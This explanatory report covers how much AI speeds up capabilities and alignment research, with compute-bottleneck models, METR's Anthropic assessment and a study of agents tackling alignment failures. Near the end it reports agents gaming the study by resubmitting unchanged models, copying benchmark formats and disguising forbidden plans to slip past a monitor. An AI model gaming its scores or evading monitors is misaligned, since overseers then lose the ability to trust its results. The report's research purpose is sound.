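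The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could match the best human attempt with less than half the compute. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have not accelerated in the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easy verification, so we can infer little from the result about the parts of alignment research that lack them.

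Weaker agents may not be able to use extra compute at all. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent much more powerful processors, but an automated reviewer's average score for its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that poor experiment design limited the agent. Compute becomes the main limit only for agents that can already choose useful experiments.

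### Can labour replace compute?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between labour and compute is above 1, they are substitutes, and a company can keep raising its research output by adding AI labour alone. If it is below 1, they are complements, and output reaches a ceiling unless compute grows too.

The ceiling can be high or low. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, research output *Y* depends on compute *K* and labour *L*. With equal weight on both, his formula is

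*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Davidson works through the case of ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83. If compute stays fixed, ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the output, and unlimited labour gives 32 times. With ρ = −1, an elasticity of 0.5, the formula turns into Amdahl's law with half the work automated, and the ceiling is only 2. Both cases have a compute bottleneck, but the first still allows a very large speed-up.

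In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so they looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

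Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. As the leading AI models grow, an experiment close to their size needs more compute, so the same amount of compute allows fewer experiments. This model gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour was useless without more of these experiments.

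The two models therefore give opposite answers from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would not change the elasticity if the true fraction stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

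Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), two of them, including Whitfill, wrote that they saw no overwhelming evidence for any proposed bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also describes the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce runaway progress if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether it does.

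An elasticity of exactly 1 lies between the two estimates and can illustrate how compute could affect the speed of alignment research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses a formula with this elasticity from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The formula multiplies the speed-up in labour, raised to the power 0.55, by the increase in compute, raised to the power 0.45. With a 2.8-fold speed-up in labour and no increase in compute, AI research would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

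In the first example, AI sped up the labour in capabilities research 5.3 times. With compute fixed, Kwa's formula converts this to an overall research speedup of 5.3^0.55, or about 2.5 times. If alignment research depends less on compute, with an exponent of 0.8 on labour, its labour speedup of 2.2 times becomes an overall speedup of 2.2^0.8, or about 1.9 times. The capabilities speedup is then about 1.3 times the alignment speedup, compared with 2.4 times for labour alone. The two overall speedups would be equal if AI could do about 76% of the work in alignment research instead of 60%.

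This advantage would shrink as companies bought more processors. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by itself would multiply the research input for capabilities by about 1.6 a year. The exponent on compute is only 0.2 for alignment research, so the same growth would multiply its input by about 1.25, and only if it received its share of the new processors.

### Wehner's forecast for ten research areas

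Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* combines feedback, compute and five other factors in one forecast. He predicts the order in which ten areas of research will reach a tenfold speed-up compared with today, but not the dates. Five of the areas are in safety research and five in capabilities research. The safety areas include AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a system could do serious harm.

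Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that should be easier to speed up. An area scores well if its tasks are short, if it needs routine engineering more than new insight, if training data is plentiful, and if researchers can easily tell whether they have succeeded. It also scores well if it needs labour more than compute, if a scheming AI would have little reason to sabotage it, and if companies have a strong incentive to automate it. He skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on each area, then averaged his scores with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own more weight.

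The overall score is a weighted average. The table gives the weights in brackets and ranks the areas by overall score, with C for capabilities and S for safety:

| Area | Overall | Task length (1.0) | Routine work (1.5) | Data (0.2) | Feedback (2.5) | Labour over compute (2.5) | Low scheming risk (0.4) | Incentive (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (C) | 7.35 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
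| Training and running efficiency (C) | 7.09 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Data generation (C) | 6.22 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Post-training methods (C) | 6.21 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations (S) | 5.93 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| AI control (S) | 5.78 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Interpretability (S) | 5.53 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
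| Pre-training algorithms (C) | 5.37 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Scalable oversight (S) | 4.76 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Alignment theory (S) | 4.04 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Capabilities research scores 6.45 on average and safety research 5.21. Agent scaffolding and training efficiency rank highest because progress in them is easy to verify, valuable to companies and not too dependent on compute. Pre-training algorithms, the methods for a model's first and largest stage of training, are the exception among the capabilities areas because, despite good feedback, they need so much compute that they rank below three safety areas. Alignment theory ranks last even though it gets the maximum score for needing almost no compute.

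Two of the five safety areas, dangerous capability evaluations and AI control, aren't alignment research in the strict sense, because they don't make a system pursue what people intend. They also scored highest. The other three, interpretability, scalable oversight and alignment theory, average 4.78, so the forecast is worse for alignment research than for safety research as a whole.

### How well does the forecast hold up?

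Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He is particularly unsure about the weights, and the two most heavily weighted factors favour different fields. Capabilities areas average 7.5 for feedback, against 3.4 for safety areas, but safety areas average 8.1 for needing labour more than compute, against 4.5 for capabilities areas.

Doubling the weight on compute from 2.5 to 5 would raise the total of the weights from 8.6 to 11.1. AI control's weighted sum would rise by 2.5 × 8.12 = 20.3, from about 49.7 to 70.0, and its overall score would rise to 70.0/11.1 = 6.31. The weighted sum for post-training methods, about 53.4, would rise by only 2.5 × 4.38 = 10.95, so their score would fall to 5.80. AI control, dangerous capability evaluations and interpretability would move ahead of post-training methods and data generation, and pre-training algorithms would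 drop to last place.

Agent scaffolding and training efficiency still lead, and capabilities research stays slightly ahead on average, at 6.00 to 5.85. The weight on compute would have to rise to about 5.4 before the averages were equal. So the order in the middle of the table is fragile, but capabilities research keeps its overall lead under fairly large changes to this one weight. If we double the weight on compute and also halve the weight on feedback, however, safety research leads by 6.16 to 5.81.

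One reader objected that the score for scheming assumes too much, since the AI systems that do this research may not be scheming. Wehner replied that he had already halved the weight of the scheming factor, and that leaving the factor out would not change his conclusion. Without it, capabilities research scores 6.34 and alignment research scores 5.40.

The same reader made a stronger objection about feedback. Once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week, developers will need even longer tasks to measure further improvement, and each test will take longer to run. Alignment researchers already use shorter substitutes, because the decisive test was never safe to run. The reader made exceptions for efficiency research, which holds a model's capabilities constant, and for pre-training, where prediction error is easy to measure. Taking two points off the feedback scores of the other three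 capabilities areas lowers data generation and post-training to about 5.6, below AI control and dangerous capability evaluations, and lowers agent scaffolding to 6.8, which is still near the top.

Another reader pointed out that all five capabilities areas belong to the current approach to building language models. Capabilities research has also depended on rarer insights, such as the 2017 invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the next large advance needs a similar insight, capabilities research may be harder to automate than these scores suggest. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if human-level AI came from a different approach. A different approach would not necessarily help alignment research, because some of what researchers had learned about aligning language models might no longer apply.

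Wehner also left out several influences on speed, including how easily researchers can split up the work, where the process has to wait for people, and whether researchers move to other areas as theirs becomes automated. A reader suggested adding how much an area benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. For instance, many crude examples of sabotage are useful for testing AI control, but many mediocre ideas for pre-training are not useful. Wehner agreed and thought this factor would favour data generation, AI control and dangerous capability evaluations.

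A weighted average also lets a strength in one factor make up for a weakness in another. Alignment theory gets more than 70% of its weighted sum from needing little compute, but plentiful compute does not help researchers who can't tell whether a theory is right. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, the slowest part of the work sets the limit, and a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless AI takes over more than 90% of the work. Wehner notes that better research could also produce a tenfold speed-up without full automation, which the simple formula leaves out. His scores can therefore suggest which areas will speed up first, but they can't be converted into speeds, so agent scaffolding's 7.35 and alignment theory's 4.04 do not mean that scaffolding will advance 1.8 times as fast.

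## How much has AI sped up capabilities research so far?

Wehner's scores are forecasts, but researchers have also begun to measure how much AI speeds up capabilities research. The most detailed measurement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

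### What METR measured

METR's evaluation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on how efficiently its algorithms used that compute. METR also saw internal surveys, counts of the code staff produced, and the company's spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

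The main measurement comes from METR, which compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR gave for the lower figure. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make some of the apparent acceleration a measurement error. Or other companies may tune their models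 to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. A single jump would raise the average for the year without meaning that later models would also arrive faster.

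Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, put it at 1.5 times or more, thezvi reports, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure was higher than the Haiku one because it included data from newer models. METR's and Haiku's figures therefore describe the same trend at different dates, and neither independently confirms the other.

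Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when its public risk report described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

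Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR's assessment the day it appeared. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

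### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Companies can also improve their models by training them with more compute. Anthropic's training compute grows from year to year, but steady growth would produce steady progress, so compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had figures for training compute in many parts of the company's work, and it is confident that faster growth in this compute did not cause the acceleration.

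Several other causes remain possible, such as better data, more staff, more compute for experiments, or a few good ideas that happened to come at the same time. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but this estimate is very uncertain and much of the reasoning behind it is secret.

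Even if we accept the 80%, AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.6, which is less than a doubling. If the new pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would now be progressing at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times its old pace. The speed-up from AI is then 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 would give speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1. All three speed-ups may be slightly too low, because researchers already had some help from coding assistants in the earlier period.

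People still direct most of the work. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the acceleration up to October 2026 came mostly from researchers working with AI, without the kind of automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028.

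METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Algorithmic improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress also depends on compute, so a large acceleration would normally require a very large increase in some other input. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. The evaluators were therefore not confirming what they already believed, though they disagreed among themselves about the result.

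The finding also bears on whether compute is a bottleneck. If extra labour were useless without more experiments, AI assistance could hardly have caused most of the acceleration unless Anthropic's experiment compute had also begun to grow faster. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detail.

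### Reasons for doubt

People outside Anthropic can't check most of METR's case. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose how much they depended on the removed material. METR also says that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing all of it would not have settled the question.

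Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap". This is a sensible reason to keep some details secret. But Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, so it also has commercial reasons for secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledged. Readers can't tell which reason applied to a given redaction.

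The index is another source of doubt because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify. Models may have improved less on work without clear answers, and METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to such work. Faster progress on the index still means that more capable systems arrive sooner, but those systems may be improving more slowly at the fuzzy tasks alignment researchers most need help with, such as weighing indirect evidence.

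Anthropic's growth rate between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, for reasons METR lists, and a low starting rate makes any later acceleration look larger. As a hypothetical example, if models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If a more normal earlier pace would have been 12.5 points a year, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

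Other considerations suggest a larger acceleration. Some growth rates had recently increased further, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR also covered only Anthropic, which sells coding tools and uses its own models heavily, so the company's gain may not be typical of the industry.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Companies have published other figures that seem more dramatic than a doubling, but most of them measure how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index shows that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of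 work, so the index depends partly on how accurate their ratings are.

If we treat the 26% as a share of working time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from automating it. Even if Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the work would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would require AI to also speed up the work that people lead, which is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

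The index may be more useful as a record of how quickly AI is taking on responsibility. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He relied on six months of data to project more than a year ahead. He also assumed the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over, although Anthropic's staff presumably handed over the easier parts first.

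OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help, such as a researcher noticing and correcting a problem, so the name could suggest more independence than the system has.

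OpenAI's claim therefore shows that AI agents can take over a substantial amount of crisp work, but not how much they speed up progress. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare its recent rate of progress with an estimate of the rate without the agents, as METR tried to do for Anthropic.

Both companies describe a similar division of labour. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic writes that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. An experienced researcher who hands experiments over to AI may get through many more of them. Useful results will increase by less if the researcher is short of good ideas to test or time to interpret the results.

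### When agents work on open-ended questions

The gap between executing research and judging it also appears in a study from outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not find the answers in existing work. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

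Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Researchers who have written a paper on a question may also judge someone else's approach to it strictly, though they know better than most people what would count as a good answer. And AI companies have trained stronger models since July. The study is still useful because it separates running experiments from producing research that experts accept, which a count of completed tasks can easily mix up. A system that fails at the second can still save researchers weeks of work by writing and running every experiment.

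This result is consistent with METR's. Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to do the research themselves, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly keep control of the questions and use AI for the parts it does well. The same agents could have been very useful to the researchers who rejected their conclusions. But the study is evidence against the idea that faster engineering has already given companies an automated researcher. It also suggests that open-ended judgement is difficult to automate in both capabilities and alignment research, since the questions came from AI research generally and not only from alignment.

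### Asking people how much faster they work

The highest figures come from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who guessed that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

METR has long been sceptical of such answers. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

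The best-known example of people misjudging how much AI helps them is a trial that METR ran in 2025. IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the design. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

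The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and even after finishing the tasks they believed it had made them 20% faster. Outside experts had forecast that AI would cut the time by 38 to 39%, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown.

We can infer little from the 2025 trial about how useful AI is in late 2026, or whether it still slows researchers down, because the models are several generations old and the developers knew their projects unusually well. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) presented newer data on how AI accelerates software developers, and in November it concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace.

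People may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If "20% faster" means a task takes 0.8 of the usual time, while the true figure was 1.19, the developers overestimated their productivity by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's twelvefold gain to about eightfold. There is no reason to expect the same error at another company with much better tools, but the example shows that the real gain could be large even if poll answers are badly wrong.

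Poll answers can also be accurate about speed but misleading about value. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to build an interactive chart that would have taken a researcher a day by hand. Without AI, the researcher would not have made the chart, because it wasn't worth a day of work. If tasks like this fill much of the week, researchers may work many times faster while the value of what they produce rises by much less.

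### How a twelvefold gain can become a twofold one

Even if the twelvefold gain is real and researchers spend it on valuable work, Anthropic as a whole could progress only about twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

She begins with the two sources of progress in AI capabilities. One is more training compute, and the other is better algorithms, which let a company get more from the same compute. Their effects multiply:

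*E* = *C* × *A*,

where *E* is "effective compute", a measure of the model's overall capability, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add (for continuous growth). Suppose each of them used to supply half of the growth. Researchers' labour improves the algorithms but doesn't make training compute grow faster. To double the total, algorithms would therefore have to improve three times as fast, because half a unit from compute plus one and a half from algorithms makes two. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

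Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress increases with the square root of labour: four times the labour doubles it, and nine times triples it. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it, she concludes that doubling the pace of overall progress would at first require researchers to do four to nine times as much work.

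We can run the same calculation in the other direction, from the gain in labour to the overall acceleration. The last two columns differ in how much of past progress came from better algorithms:

| Gain in researchers' labour | Faster progress in algorithms | Overall, if algorithms supplied half of past progress | Overall, if they supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
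| 6 times | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 times | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

On these assumptions, a true twelvefold gain in labour would speed up overall progress by a little more than a factor of two, close to METR's estimate. But a sixfold gain would fit that estimate almost as well, so staff could have overstated their gain by a factor of two. The agreement between the polls and the index is therefore weak evidence that the polls are right. The model is also very simple, and if experiments matter more than Cotra assumes, the same gain in labour would produce less progress.

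In her figures, a tenfold increase in labour means that each researcher can do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and writing. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would have to divide up the work and keep each other informed. An AI system that wrote code ten times as fast but didn't speed up meetings or decisions would also count as less than a tenfold increase.

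Cotra also argues that the required gain should grow over time, because a company that progresses twice as fast uses up the easier improvements twice as fast, and each new one takes more work to find. Before AI contributed much, Anthropic could offset this by hiring and buying more compute. Hiring has not sped up enough to support the new pace, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months of faster progress, maintaining a doubled pace requires a labour gain of about ten times. If the gain stayed at that level while good ideas kept getting harder to find, Anthropic's progress would slow down again.

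## How much has AI sped up alignment research so far?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole. METR could estimate an acceleration at Anthropic because it had a capabilities index with scores going back years. Alignment researchers have no such index, and Chen and colleagues write that it is hard to measure whether automation brings aligned AI closer. The available evidence is narrower. In two 2026 studies, researchers working with Anthropic gave AI agents a specific alignment problem and compared the results with human work. Anthropic has also disclosed how much of its research compute goes to safety.

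### Ten failures, five agents

In the larger study, from August 2026, Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that other researchers had already studied and built benchmarks for:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
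| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that contradicts its own belief |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
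| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that still had plenty of room to improve. Four AI agents then searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. After that, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the failure in parallel, each repeating the same cycle:

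1. The agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searched the web and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it had any results, so that it couldn't invent a rationale for a lucky score afterwards.
3. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, checked the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, copied the behaviour of a stronger model or differed from the agent's description.
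4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted its result and code where the other four could build on them.

The agents worked for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. They were not allowed to train the small model to imitate a stronger one, such as Claude. This ban makes the test more relevant to future systems, because a developer aligning the most capable model in existence would have no stronger model to imitate.

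### How the score works

Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The baseline is the small model's score before the agent trains it, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. If a model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap, since (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

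The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. For three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. One zero makes the whole product zero, so a method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores nothing, however well it does on the others. Some invented results show the effect:

| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
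|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Method C has the lowest ordinary average but the highest geometric mean, because it helps equally on all three benchmarks. Such a method is more likely to have changed the model's behaviour in general. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to new tests.

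A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, also tested for the same failure in new circumstances. The one for prompt injection, for example, moved the attack into a setting where the model was using tools.

A capability check tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. It disqualified a method only if the model's score had clearly fallen, which at these sample sizes meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check therefore rules out a collapse in capability but not a substantial loss, which a company might well refuse to accept in a model it sells.

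### What the agents achieved

The agents improved the overall score on all ten failures. On deception, their best method closed 82% of the gap. For every failure, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke another into misbehaving. In conversations of up to five turns, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Those models were still small, but in a further test the agents spent a week working on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together.

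The human comparison used 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents' main advantage in this test was their low cost. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each for use of the model. A single human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200, at the researchers' pay of $150 an hour. These figures exclude the processors and the human work of choosing and checking the benchmarks.

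### Was the comparison fair?

The human researchers could not iterate, while the agents could revise a method after seeing it fail. Each researcher described an idea for the study's team to implement, but never got to see the result and adjust the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the capability check, a problem of the sort a researcher might have fixed on a second attempt. On the other four, the agents took longer to pull ahead, 8.6 hours on average.

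Iteration may have mattered a lot for the deception ideas. The best human idea and the best agent method shared a core approach of training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. They differed mainly in their refinements, which an agent with a running score is well placed to find.

The agents' results also benefit from selection. Their score for each failure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The held-out benchmark guards against this in testing whether a method works at all, but the comparison with the human ideas used the scores the agents had been trying to raise.

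Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not claim a direct contest. They see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

They also looked at whether agents need human direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But every run began with a survey of methods that came largely from earlier human research. When they removed the survey from one run on sycophancy, the fraction of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests the agents drew on earlier human work.

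The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (a few attempts did more than one of these). Only one cheating attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a winning method.

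Cheating at that rate did little damage here, but the rate includes only the cheating that another Claude model caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that optimised harder for a high score could tamper with the scoring or select only its favourable runs.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Developers who want AI to help align its successors need weaker models to improve stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the model being trained was only slightly stronger. The early version had received some initial training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

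Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures at once, as measured by Petri. The rules excluded any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it recognise tests more often. The last rule addresses part of Lermen's worry about selecting for models that spot tests.

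In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That solution used only around 2,400 training examples, whereas published training pipelines for open models have used from about 300,000 to over a million human or machine comparisons.

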